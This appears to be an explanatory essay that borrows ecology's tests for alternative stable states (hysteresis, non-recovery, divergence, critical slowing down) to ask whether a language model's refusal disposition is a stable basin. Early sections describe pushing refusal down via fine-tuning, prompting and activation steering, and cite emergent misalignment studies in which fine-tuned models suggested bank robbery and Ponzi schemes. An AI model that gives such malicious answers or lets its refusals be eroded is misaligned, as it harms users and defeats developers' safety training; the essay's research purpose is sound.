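# Testing whether a language model's disposition is a stable basin or a shallow tendency

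## What a stable basin is and what else could explain a persistent behavior

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to behave in particular ways, such as answering questions, keeping a polite tone, and refusing to help with crimes. This further training gives the model dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many inputs. Researchers measure a disposition as a rate or a score, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

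Refusal depends heavily on that later training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One had the usual safety training. For the other, a "helpful-only" version, the developers had filtered refusals out of the training data and then rewarded the model for answering every query. Suppose a model with the usual training refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and somebody pushes the figure down to 40 and then stops. The rate might climb back towards 95, stay at 40, or keep falling. People who call a disposition stable or shallow are predicting what happens at this point, but they often don't make clear which outcome they predict.

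### States, basins and disturbances

Ecologists have argued over the same question about lakes, reefs and fish stocks for decades, using terms from the mathematics of dynamical systems. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables and the rules that change their values over time. These variables are called state variables, and the amount of algae in a lake might be one. A control parameter is an outside condition that affects the system but isn't affected by it, such as the fertilizer washing in from nearby farms.

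An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which the system returns after small disturbances. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. When two or more attractors exist under the same outside conditions, ecologists call them alternative stable states. The usual picture is a ball on hilly ground, with a valley for each attractor and a ridge between neighboring basins.

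In ordinary speech, "stability" can mean either resilience or recovery rate. Resilience is the largest disturbance from which a system still returns to the same attractor, while recovery rate is how fast it returns after a small one. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, illustrated the difference with the spruce budworm, an insect that had devastated the fir forests of eastern Canada six times since the early 1700s and was very rare between outbreaks. Its population did not settle quickly back to a resting level, yet the insect, its predators and the forest all persisted, and Holling argued that the swings kept the system going. Measuring how fast a system recovers therefore doesn't show how large a disturbance it can recover from.

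Disturbances differ too. A pulse ends, like a single storm; a press is kept up, like a permanent rise in temperature.

### Three systems under the same pushes

Let x stand for a disposition, with +1 for a model that reliably refuses and −1 for one that reliably complies. The scale is arbitrary, and nobody has shown that refusal follows any of the equations below. They are useful as the simplest examples of three different behaviors.

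A system with two wells obeys

dx/dt = h + x − x³

where the left side is the speed at which x changes and h is the control parameter. The term x drives the system further in whichever direction it already leans, and −x³ reins it in once it has gone far enough. With h = 0 the speed is zero at −1, 0 and +1. Small displacements die out around −1 and +1, and they grow around 0, so 0 is the boundary between the basins and the refusing state can absorb any downward push smaller than 1.

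Changing h tilts the ground, and one of the wells disappears once h goes beyond ±√(4/27), about ±0.385. These are the heights of the curve x − x³ at its peak and trough, which are at x = ±1/√3, about ±0.577. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025) uses the same equation for parts of the climate such as the Greenland ice sheet, with −1 as the pre-industrial state, +1 as the state after collapse, and warming in the role of h.

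A system with one well obeys

dx/dt = −k(x − h)

and heads for h from wherever it happens to be. To make the comparison fair, let h start at 1, so that this system also rests at +1, and let k = 2. The two-well system has a recovery rate of 2 near +1 as well, because the slope of x − x³ at that point is 1 − 3 = −2.

Without a restoring force, dx/dt = h, where h is zero unless something is pushing. The state therefore stays wherever the last push left it, like a ball on flat ground.

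All three start at +1 in the table below. A pulse shifts x instantly, while a press lowers h for ten units of time and then restores it.

| Disturbance | Two wells | One well | No restoring force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse of −0.8 | returns to 1 | returns to 1 | stays at 0.2 |
| Pulse of −1.2 | moves on to −1 | returns to 1 | stays at −0.2 |
| Pulse of −2 | stays at −1 | returns to 1 | stays at −1 |
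| Press of −0.3 | sinks to 0.79, then returns to 1 | sinks to 0.70, then returns to 1 | slides to −2 and stays |
| Press of −0.5 | falls to −1.19, then settles at −1 | sinks to 0.50, then returns to 1 | slides to −4 and stays |

After the pulse of −2, the two-well system and the system with no restoring force both end up at −1 and stay there. An observer who knows only that the behavior changed and stayed changed cannot tell whether the system has moved to a second basin or has no restoring force. A further pulse of +0.5 would distinguish them, because the two-well system would return to −1 while the other would stay at −0.5.

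Return is no better as evidence for alternative stable states, because only a push that crosses the boundary between them shows that the boundary exists. After the pulse of −0.8, the one-well and two-well systems both return to their original state. The two-well system starts more slowly because the pulse leaves it near its boundary. After one time unit it has reached only 0.49, against 0.89 for the one-well system, but an observer who didn't already know the equations couldn't infer much from that difference. After a pulse of −0.1 the difference nearly disappears, with values of 0.984 and 0.986 after one time unit.

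The effect of a press also depends on how long it lasts. Under a press of −0.5 the upper well no longer exists, but the system takes about five time units to slide past 0. If the press is lifted after four units, the system is at roughly 0.3 and climbs back to +1, so an observer may wrongly conclude that a press of that strength is harmless. After ten units the system has finished falling, and it stays down when h returns to 0. It goes back up only when h rises past +0.385. This is hysteresis, in which the system switches down at one value of the control parameter and back up at another. Ecologists have designed some of their tests around it.

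### Telling a well from flat ground

Holling faced this choice with the herring and whitefish of the Great Lakes. If fish stocks had no restoring force, which Holling called neutral stability, a stock depleted by fishing should have stayed roughly the same size once fishing eased. Instead, after the populations had dropped to a certain point, they kept declining even though fishing had eased. Similarly, the two-well system keeps moving after the pulse of −1.2 ends.

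A rival explanation, which is also relevant beyond fish, is that the lakes were becoming more polluted. The growing pollution was a press that never ended, and under such a press even a system with a single well will stay away from its old state. Holling replied that the herring fell in the early 1920s, before the worst of the deterioration. This is a fair reply for the herring, but it relies on catch records, which Holling admitted exaggerate how sudden such collapses are.

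Neuroscientists have tested for stable basins under cleaner conditions. Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and collaborators trained mice to lick left or right according to a sound, but only after a short delay, so each mouse had to remember its choice. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares the candidate explanations to a ball on flat ground and a ball that falls into one of two valleys. On flat ground, random noise accumulates, so brain activity should vary more from trial to trial as the delay goes on, but it varied less. The researchers also disturbed the neurons with light during the delay. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a later review, reports that the activity either recovered quickly or switched to the pattern for the opposite side. The recovery is evidence against flat ground. The switches are evidence against a single valley, because the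 activity settled into either of two patterns under the same conditions.

This is much stronger evidence than either persistence or return alone. Obtaining it required repeated trials, a brief disturbance and a record of where the activity went afterwards.

"Shallow tendency" seems like a poor label because it can mean three things. The first is a small basin. With h at −0.3, the two-well system still has a refusing state at 0.79, but the boundary has moved up to 0.34, so a push of 0.45 is now enough to cross it, instead of 1. The second is a single well whose position depends entirely on outside conditions, so the model refuses while its instructions favor refusal and stops when they change. The third is no well at all, so every small push has a lasting effect. Without a well, ten well-spaced pulses of −0.1 would move the disposition from +1 to 0, whereas with either kind of well it would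 recover from each pulse before the next. These three cases call for different precautions, so a writer who uses "shallow" should say which one they mean.

### Three ways to push a language model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts the weights, and fine-tuning changes them again by training a finished model further. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, each fine-tuning set held about 6,000 questions with answers on a subject such as health, law or car maintenance.

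Prompting changes a model's context but not its weights. The context is all the text the model uses to produce the next token: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from context to output. The experimenter picks a vector, a list of numbers that corresponds to some trait, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations while the model runs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one way to steer flattery. A second model writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it, and the experimenter extracts the vector from these pairs. A negative strength then reduces the trait. The amount of steering is hard to standardize because, as *VSPO* (2026) notes, the effects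 depend heavily on how the vector is built, the layer of the network where it is added and the strength. Too much steering also makes the output incoherent, so Wang and colleagues raised the strength only as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

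A version that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice, for instance, suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The change is only partial. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates between about 17% and 35%, depending on the model and the subject of the training data, along with weaker activity in internal features linked to refusal. The change also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 on different questions. A single x is a crude summary because the model could have switched completely on some questions and hardly moved on others, and an average would not show the difference.

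The broad shift produced by a narrow push is not enough to show a second basin, because a model on flat ground can also move a long way and in many directions. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data removed some of a model's alignment. We would expect such drift if there were no restoring force, but a small basin, or a single basin under sustained pressure, could also produce it.

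Applying the three systems to a language model requires first choosing a state variable. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) point out in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* that the line between variable and parameter is often a modelling choice, and Khona and Fiete treat the connections between neurons as parameters over short periods and as variables over long ones. Likewise, a language model's weights are fixed within a conversation, while the text and activations change. During fine-tuning, the weights are the state, and the training data and settings are the outside conditions.

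Whether a behavior's persistence or return is evidence of a stable basin depends on how the model was perturbed. Once fine-tuning stops, nothing acts on the weights, so the altered model keeps its new behavior even without a basin, just as a ball on flat ground stays where it was pushed. After a prompt, a new conversation starts from the same weights and an empty context, so the old behavior returns whether or not it had a basin. Within the same conversation, the prompt stays in the context after the user changes the subject, so it is a sustained perturbation even if it looked brief. A steering vector can be removed cleanly, but the text the model wrote under its influence stays in the context and affects everything it writes next.

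## How ecologists test for alternative stable states

Ecologists have the same trouble interpreting persistence and return, and they have argued since the late 1960s about what evidence would show that an ecosystem has alternative stable states. A lake that stays murky may be in a second stable state, may still be under the pressure that made it murky, or may be recovering too slowly for anyone to notice.

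### The dispute over proof

In 1947 the plant ecologist A. S. Watt described patches of vegetation that differed although they seemed to share the same environment. Paige and colleagues treat this as an early source of the idea of alternative stable states. Lewontin supplied the mathematics in 1969. He wrote that in a nonlinear system "local stability does not imply global stability" (quoted in Beisner et al., 2003), so a community can return to its original state after every small disturbance and still end up in a different one after a large disturbance.

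Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* followed in 1973, and in 1977 May applied the idea to models of grazing, harvesting, insect pests and parasites. In these models, a graph of equilibrium against an external condition can fold back on itself, so that some values of the condition allow two stable equilibria, one high and one low, with an unstable one between them.

Sutherland submerged empty plates in the sea and followed the sponges, barnacles and other animals that settled on them. Different communities took over different plates, and in 1974 he called multiple stable points "an undeniable reality". He could not replicate the result. Schröder, Persson and De Roos, in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (2005), count the plates as evidence against alternative stable states, because in eight years of observation the contrasting communities did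 not last through one turnover of their members. Scheffer and Carpenter, in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (2003), point out that a mass of settlers can hold a surface until the whole generation dies of old age. A community can therefore persist because its members live long, even if it is not in a stable basin.

In 1983 Connell and Sousa reviewed the examples that theorists often cited and found a serious fault in every one. Capon, Lynch and colleagues (2015) list the faults in *Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems*: the physical environment differed between the two states, a state lasted only while somebody maintained it artificially, or the evidence was inadequate. Connell and Sousa asked for contrasting states under identical conditions, each lasting through at least one complete turnover, when new individuals have replaced everything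 that was alive at the end of the disturbance. They required a turnover because a stand of old trees can look stable for a century even if no seedlings survive beneath it.

The demand for identical conditions was harder to apply. Underwater plants keep lake water clear, so lakes with and without them will differ in light, and a strict reader could reject the comparison for that reason alone. Peterson objected to this strictness in 1984, and Scheffer and Carpenter later agreed that it would exclude many of the most important cases. They require only outside conditions to match, meaning those that the system doesn't itself change. This seems right, but as Schröder and colleagues note, when organisms alter their surroundings, the experimenter must also show that the organisms cause the difference in conditions and not the other way round.

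Peterson still held that "only by experiments could one convincingly demonstrate multiple stable states", because two sites that look alike may differ in some way that nobody has measured.

### Four conclusive tests

Schröder and colleagues accept four kinds of experiment. The last three columns of the table give the results that they found for each.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Result if there are two stable states | Positive | Negative | Inconclusive |
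|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | slowly changes an outside condition, then reverses it | the system switches at different values on the way out and on the way back | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-recovery | applies a pulse, stops and waits | after a large enough pulse, the system stays in the new state | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Divergence | starts several copies from different states under the same conditions | the copies settle in different states | 6 | 2 | 5 |
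| Random divergence | starts several copies alike and treats them alike | chance differences lead the copies to different states | 3 | 1 | 1 |

**Discontinuity** is the direct test for hysteresis. The experimenter changes the condition in steps, waiting at each step for the system to settle. After the system jumps to a different state, the experimenter reverses the steps. The condition has to go past the threshold, because the system's rate of change exactly at the threshold is zero. The same system also has to go through the full sequence in both directions. In an experiment on lake plants, Morris and colleagues gave separate tanks different nutrient levels, which cannot show whether a tank's history matters.

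The only conclusive example used baker's yeast. Zamamiri, Birol and Hjortsø grew it in a vessel with a constant flow of fresh medium and varied the flow speed. The culture could either hold steady or oscillate. It switched from one state to the other at a certain flow speed, but did not switch back when the speed returned to that value. They never reached the speed at which it would switch back, so they did not trace the full loop, but their result was enough to show that the culture's state depended on its history.

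Changing the condition too fast produces false hysteresis. Scheffer and Carpenter warn that any system will trace something like a loop unless it responds much faster than the condition changes. In the one-well system from the previous section, if h falls at a steady speed r, x stays above h by r/k. When h rises again, x stays below it by the same amount, so the two passes differ by 2r/k at any given h. With k = 2 and h moving by 0.5 per time unit, the gap is 0.5. Halving the speed halves the gap, and a slow enough sweep nearly removes it. In the two-well system, the switching points also move closer together as the sweep slows, but they always stay at least about 0.77 apart. It is therefore worth repeating a discontinuity test at a lower speed before trusting the result.

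Testing for **non-recovery** requires a pulse, or temporary disturbance, because Beisner et al. require the new state to persist without continued manipulation. Otherwise, lasting pressure on a system with only one stable state could explain the change, as pollution might have in the Great Lakes. A press, or sustained disturbance, is useful only if the experimenter eventually removes it and observes the result. Paige and colleagues consider a press more informative than a pulse for detecting hysteresis.

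The pulse must have a noticeable effect, and the original species must be able to return. If an isolated pond stays without fish after they are removed, the reason may only be that no fish could get in. The experimenter must then wait long enough to see whether the new state lasts. When Paine removed starfish from a rocky shore, mussels spread over the rock and still occupied it 15 years later. But the mussel population was ageing and shrinking, and new mussels could not replace the largest ones once the starfish were back. Schröder and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as inconclusive.

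A better case comes from Schmitz, who removed grasshopper-hunting spiders from an old field. The plant community recovered after one year without spiders, but after two or more years a single goldenrod species stayed dominant. Varying the size of the disturbance shows roughly where the edge of the basin lies, which a single large pulse cannot do.

In **divergence** experiments, researchers start copies of the system in different states instead of disturbing it. Scheffer and colleagues put waterweed, which grows below the surface, and duckweed, which floats on it, into eight-liter tanks in different proportions. After 57 days, one plant or the other dominated each tank, depending on the starting proportions. Chase ran a similar experiment with snails and predatory water bugs in small artificial ponds. Some ponds ended with many large snails and others with few small ones, but only at intermediate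 levels of productivity. If Chase had tested only higher or lower levels, the ponds would all have ended in one state, and a reader might have concluded that the system never has more than one.

Ecologists can also use the order in which species arrive as the starting difference, provided every species gets a chance to invade. Warren and colleagues tested each community of single-celled organisms against every species missing from it. They found no alternative stable states, only a cycle between two sets of species that were each open to invasion. With a less thorough experiment, they could easily have stopped at one of the sets and concluded that it was stable.

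In a **random divergence** test, ecologists treat copies of a system identically and see whether chance leads them to different states. McCauley and colleagues did this with tanks of water fleas and algae, and the populations settled into two different kinds of cycle. An attractor can evidently be a repeating pattern as well as a fixed level. Chaos could also make identical tanks diverge, but each tank would then fluctuate in its own way, whereas these fell into consistent groups. The test gives little information about the cause of the divergence, and with enough random variation the copies may cross between basins too often for anyone to tell the basins apart.

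### What 35 experiments found

To apply the turnover criterion, Schröder and colleagues divided each experiment's observation time after the manipulation ended by the life span of the longest-lived species. They counted a result of 1 or more as a complete turnover. The life spans were often rough figures for a whole group of organisms, and it isn't clear what "life span" means for a plant that spreads by budding, such as duckweed.

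Of the 35 experiments, 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Of the rest, 13 found alternative stable states and 8 found none. The reviewers accepted six of the 13 positive results despite minor inconsistencies, because other studies of the same systems supported them.

One of the negative cases shows how much the waiting time matters. Valone and colleagues studied dry grassland that had turned to shrubs under cattle grazing. The grass had not recovered on land that had been free of cattle for 20 years, but it had on land free of cattle for 39 years. The 20-year plot alone would have looked like a clear case of non-recovery. Schröder and colleagues put the turnover time here at about four decades, but only after the fact, so the case is better as a warning about short studies than as a check on the turnover rule.

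Conclusive experiments found alternative stable states more often in the laboratory (10 of 12) than in the field (3 of 9). If the setting made no difference, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The three positive field experiments studied Schmitz's spiders, Chase's ponds and an Arctic salt marsh that geese had stripped bare. Marsh plots that Handa and colleagues fenced off from the geese still had no vegetation 13 years later. Earlier experiments had found a feedback in which the loss of plants makes the soil saltier and the salt keeps new plants out.

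The gap has at least two plausible explanations. Constant conditions in a laboratory may reveal basins that weather and other disturbances hide outdoors, or they may create basins that no natural system has. Laboratories also mostly used small, fast-breeding organisms, while the field studies used many long-lived ones. The review cannot separate these explanations. It considers the difference in time scale an unlikely cause, because the number of conclusive tests was similar in both settings. But those were 12 of 16 laboratory experiments and 9 of 19 field experiments, so a much larger share of the field experiments was inconclusive.

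A negative result is also hard to interpret because the push may have been too small, or the outside conditions may have been beyond the range in which two states exist. Schröder and colleagues think small pushes are an unlikely explanation for their negative cases, because most of the experimenters had removed a species completely or cleared the whole plot. Scheffer and Carpenter question whether a single state should be the default assumption. Proving that a system has only one attractor would require showing that it ends up in the same state from every starting state, and wrongly assuming one attractor could make pollution seem easy to reverse. Schröder and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims two states in a given system. Their rule seems better for a scientific claim, given that 8 of the 21 conclusive tests came out negative, but a manager deciding how much pollution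 to risk has good reason to be more cautious about assuming a single state.

### Why jumps, two-peaked data and feedbacks fall short

Ecologists can't repeat an ocean's history, so many claims about large ecosystems depend on records and maps. The most striking kind of record is a time series with an abrupt shift, but such a shift can happen without a second basin. The outside condition may itself have jumped. The system may respond steeply to a smoothly changing condition but have only one resting state for each value, so that it would switch back at the same value if the condition reversed. It may also be going through a long cycle. Ecologists often cited sudden changes in the North Pacific as shifts between stable states, but longer records suggested to Chavez and colleagues that the changes were part of a regular oscillation over decades. Common statistical practices can also produce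 apparent shifts. Spencer and colleagues analyzed more than 300 biological time series from the sea and found that the apparent shifts were artifacts of gradual trends.

The equivalent pattern in space is a distribution with two peaks. Scheffer and Carpenter show one for 158 Dutch ditches, in which floating plants tend to cover either very little of the surface or nearly all of it. Two attractors would produce this pattern, with few ditches in between, but so would differences in fertilizer, if some ditches received a lot and others received little. Even if fertilizer levels were spread evenly across their range, a steep response to fertilizer would produce two peaks, because most ditches would be either below or above the threshold, where the response curve is flat.

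In space-for-time substitution, ecologists survey many places at one moment instead of following one place over a long time. According to Paige and colleagues, this works only if the places share the same general conditions, the sample includes places from more than one basin, and each place has had time to approach its attractor. These conditions are close to the facts in dispute, so two peaks in the data are weak evidence of alternative stable states on their own. A single peak is also weak evidence against them, because statistical tests often miss a real second peak in small datasets.

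A plot of the state against the outside condition is slightly better evidence if two separate lines fit it better than one. This accounts for the measured condition, but an unmeasured difference or a steep threshold can still explain the result.

Other researchers look for the mechanism. In a positive feedback loop, a change in one part of the system comes back around to reinforce itself. Mathematicians have proved that a broad class of models cannot have two stable states without such a loop. The reverse does not hold, and Paige and colleagues give an example with two competing species. With a small migration rate of 0.1 for each, the first species follows

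dN₁/dt = N₁(1 − N₁ − cN₂) + 0.1

and the second follows the same equation with N₁ and N₂ exchanged. Here c is the strength of competition between the species. More of one species means less of the other, which in turn means more of the first, so the loop is positive for any c above zero. With c = 2 the system has two stable states, in which one species sits at about 0.89 and the other at 0.11, or the reverse. With c = 0.5 the loop is still there, but both species settle at about 0.75 from any starting point. Each species now limits its own growth more than it limits its rival's.

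An experiment that proves a feedback exists therefore shows only that two states are possible. To learn whether they exist, ecologists have to measure the strength of the feedback against everything that opposes it, or run one of the four tests.

### Lakes, reefs and savannas

Shallow lakes, which can be either murky or clear, are the textbook case. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes how each state maintains itself. In murky water, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so waves and feeding fish stir up the bare mud. The small animals that eat algae also have no plants to hide among, so fish keep their numbers low. In clear water, plants hold down the mud, take up nutrients and shelter these animals.

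Several lakes have behaved as this account predicts. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, the amount of stoneworts, a group of underwater plants, differed at the same phosphorus level depending on whether phosphorus was rising or falling. Temporarily reducing the fish in an English gravel pit left the water clear for a long time. Lake Zwemlust, also in the Netherlands, stayed clear for six years after a similar treatment, but then began to turn cloudy again. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the benefits of removing fish usually fade within 5 to 10 years unless nutrients also fall.

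Davidson and colleagues also examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the northeastern United States. They reasoned that averaging over several years should remove the effects of unusual weather and other temporary influences. If only one state exists for each nutrient level, the averages should fall closer to a single line relating algae to nutrients. If two exist, the lakes should form two groups that averaging will not merge. In the lakes with five years of data, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in five-year averages. Neither the distribution of algae amounts nor that of deviations from the line had two peaks, and the results matched simulations of lakes with one state.

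This is good evidence that shallow lakes do not generally have two states, but weaker evidence about any particular lake. Only 99 of the 902 lakes had enough data for a five-year average, and only 27 of those had the intermediate nutrient levels where two states are most likely. The researchers found no sign of two states in those 27 lakes either, but the sample is small for detecting a second peak.

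Ecologists can disagree about lakes such as Veluwe because a lag looks much like hysteresis. Davidson and colleagues cite delays of 10 to 15 years before fish and plants respond to a change in nutrients. Phosphorus in the mud, long-lived fish and buried seeds all remain from earlier conditions. To tell a lag from hysteresis, ecologists would have to change the nutrients much more slowly and see whether this shrinks the gap between the nutrient levels at which the lake declines and recovers. For a lake, that could take a lifetime.

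Reviews of the wider literature have found few well-supported cases. Capon and colleagues found 135 papers on sudden change in fresh water, of which 50 claimed evidence of an abrupt shift and met the conditions for closer study. Of these, 27 met criteria based on Peterson's, and 19 of the 27 claimed a nonlinear change. Only five followed the ecosystem beyond the end of a pulse. For estuaries and coastal waters, Mac Nally et al. (2014) started with 376 papers, kept 98 and, by Capon and colleagues' count, found eight compelling cases of a stark change. A study of nine long lake records, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), concluded that many accepted shifts do not qualify as critical transitions, the kind of jump expected when an attractor disappears. Yet *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) calls shallow lakes the canonical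 example of that kind of jump.

For coral reefs, the dispute is about whether the pressure ever ended. Caribbean reefs had received extra nutrients from the land for years, and fishing had removed many of the fish that eat algae. Sea urchins took over the grazing until a disease killed them, and algae then covered the reefs. In a model by Mumby and colleagues, this change could be a move to a second stable state. Where coral is plentiful, it settles in the gaps that grazing fish open up, and where algae are plentiful, they grow faster than moderate grazing can remove them. In *Phase shifts and stable states*, Dudgeon, Aronson and colleagues (2010) think a changed environment explains the algae without a second basin. If so, coral should return to the extent that people restore the conditions in which it used to dominate.

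The two accounts predict different things for a restored reef, but both are consistent with algae persisting on a reef that is still overfished. Mumby and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to experiment on a system that changes slowly and is often disturbed. Schröder and colleagues found only three conclusive marine experiments, and none found alternative stable states.

The evidence on savanna and forest comes mostly from satellites. In tropical regions with intermediate rainfall, tree cover tends to be either low or high, with few places in between. The favored explanation is that grass carries fires that stop young trees from maturing, while a closed forest shades out the grass and so keeps fire away. In one model, fire spreads easily only where grass covers more than about 40% of the land, and this sharp threshold helps produce two stable states.

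Critics reply that the places also differ in ways other than rainfall, which could produce the two peaks. Paige and colleagues also cite recent work suggesting that researchers instead underestimate the range where both states are possible, because they leave out the effects of vegetation on climate. The fire feedback makes two states more plausible than the satellite data alone would, but neither shows that a particular piece of savanna would stay forest if somebody planted trees there.

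### Transients that look stable

A transient is a system's behavior on the way to an attractor. It may last for decades, so it can look like a stable state in a study of ordinary length. The grassland that took between 20 and 39 years to recover was in a transient, and Lake Zwemlust probably was too during its clear years.

Long transients can arise when a slow part of the system holds back a fast one. Algae can multiply within days, but the mud beneath them may take decades to change. A system can also stay for a long time near the place where an attractor has just disappeared. In the two-well system, a press of h = −0.39 is barely strong enough to remove the upper well, and x then takes about 31 time units to fall from 1 to below 0, compared with about five under h = −0.5. For most of that time x hardly moves, so an observer who stopped after 20 units would wrongly report that it was in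 a stable state.

The turnover criterion removes many but not all of these false cases, because mud and soil can outlast several generations of the organisms that live on them. The distinction also affects what to do next, since a transient will eventually end without help, while a system in a second basin will stay there until something pushes it out. Paige and colleagues suggest planning for both possibilities, because ecologists often cannot distinguish them using field data.

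Some systems may never settle. If fires or storms come more than once per turnover, the community is always recovering from the last disturbance, and the records will never show the stable states it might have reached. Schröder and colleagues argue that attractors can still matter in such a system, because the basin it is in determines which way it moves between disturbances.

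## Recovery rates, flickering and critical slowing down in ecology

Each of the four tests requires ecologists to push a system into a different state or to start it in one. They don't want to do that to a fishery or a drinking-water reservoir, so they have also looked for evidence in much smaller movements. They disturb the system too weakly to push it across any boundary and time its return, or they record how it fluctuates as weather and chance events affect it. If these movements change in a recognizable way as the system nears a threshold, ecologists could use them as a warning of collapse.

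### Why recovery slows near a threshold

Suppose the two-well system, dx/dt = h + x − x³, rests at some x* in its upper well, and a small pulse displaces it by u. As long as u is small, it follows

du/dt ≈ −λu, where λ = 3x*² − 1

so the displacement shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt), and λ is the recovery rate. At h = 0 the resting state is 1 and λ is 2. As h falls, x* slides down towards 1/√3, where 3x*² equals 1 and λ is zero. It gets there at h ≈ −0.385, exactly when the upper well disappears. Critical slowing down is this fall of the recovery rate towards zero as an attractor is about to disappear. The lower well behaves in the same way as h rises towards +0.385.

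Slower recovery also changes how a system fluctuates when nobody is deliberately disturbing it. After one time unit, a fraction exp(−λ) of any displacement remains, and the random shocks that arrive in the meantime are unrelated to it. The correlation between values one time unit apart, a form of autocorrelation, is therefore exp(−λ), which rises as recovery slows. The variance rises too, because the effects of old shocks are still present when new ones arrive. If shocks add variance at a rate of σ² and recovery removes it at 2λ times its current size, the two balance at a variance of σ²/(2λ).

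| h | Resting state | Distance to the boundary | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance, relative to h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

The change begins early but is slow at first. Halfway to the threshold, the recovery rate is still 1.35 and the variance is only about 1.5 times its original value. Most of the increase in variance comes close to the threshold, where the approximation also stops working. With σ = 0.1, the fluctuations at h = 0 have a standard deviation of 0.05, a twentieth of the distance to the boundary. At h = −0.38 the formula gives 0.16, which is more than the distance to the boundary at that point, so the system would probably have left the well already.

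Resilience is hard to measure directly, because finding the largest disturbance a system can survive means disturbing it until it fails to recover. In *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, van Nes and Scheffer (2007) therefore proposed the recovery rate after a small pulse as a substitute. This could work because resilience and recovery rate fall together as the threshold approaches, as the table shows. But there is no fixed conversion between them. If everything in the two-well system happened ten times faster, its recovery rate at h = 0 would be 20, but the boundary would be no further away. So it makes sense to compare a lake's recovery rate with the same lake's rate in earlier years, but not with a forest's.

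### Flickering

Stronger noise may push the system across the boundary long before the well disappears, and may later push it back. Ecologists call this repeated switching flickering. At h = 0, the two-well system would practically never switch with σ = 0.1, but with σ = 0.4 it switches about once every hundred time units, by a standard approximation. With the same noise and a tilt of h = −0.1, only about a quarter of the way to the threshold, it spends about ten times as long in the lower well as in the upper one.

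Flickering also raises the variance, because the system alternates between values around −1 and +1. Noise of this strength produces a variance of about 0.04 within one well, but a record that includes both wells has a variance near 1. The autocorrelation is high too, because a system in the upper well now will probably still be there one time unit later. Both statistics are therefore high even at h = 0, where recovery within each well has not slowed, so an ecologist should look at the record itself before treating them as signs of slowing.

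Flickering is better evidence of a second basin than slowing is, because a flickering system visits both states. It also shows roughly where the two states are and how much time the system spends in each. But the usual objections to two-peaked data still apply. For example, a one-well system would look as if it were flickering if an outside condition kept jumping between two values.

The speed of each jump can help separate these cases. Scheffer and Carpenter describe a statistical test that relies on a system speeding up as it moves away from a basin boundary. In the two-well system at h = 0, the speed is zero at the boundary and reaches its maximum at ±0.577, more than halfway to the new state. If h suddenly jumps in the one-well system, x moves fastest at the start and slows down until it reaches its new resting place. But the available tests need long records with many jumps, and few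 such records exist for ecosystems.

The best-known field case is Lake Erhai in China. Diatoms are microscopic algae whose glassy shells survive in lake mud, so a sediment core shows which species lived in the lake and when. In 2012 Rong Wang, John Dearing and colleagues reported that the mix of diatoms in Erhai had shifted abruptly around 2001, after 10 to 30 years of flickering. Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, suspected that the flickering in this record came from the data processing, though they accepted that some sediment records may show it.

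Sediment records are vulnerable to this kind of mistake. Filling in missing years from the samples on either side makes neighboring values more alike, which raises the autocorrelation. Deeper layers are often more compressed, so each sample averages over more years and the distant past appears less variable than the recent past. Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2013) answered the criticism in *Wang et al. reply*. Even so, a single lake is weak evidence for flickering as a warning sign when specialists disagree about whether the lake flickered.

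### Experiments with yeast, cyanobacteria and a lake

The cleanest demonstration of slowing uses baker's yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell benefits from the sucrose its neighbors break down, and the population grows fastest at intermediate densities. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) used this in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* to build a population with a real threshold. Every day they moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh sucrose solution and discarded the rest. A dilution factor of 750, for instance, meant keeping one cell in 750.

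They first located the two states. At each of eight dilution factors, they started cultures at many different densities and followed them for several days. At a factor of 250, the cultures always reached a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, dense cultures survived and sparse ones died out, and the critical density between them rose with the dilution factor. At higher factors, every culture died. They also tested resilience directly by exposing cultures to salty water for a day. Cultures at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones, which had been stable until then, went extinct.

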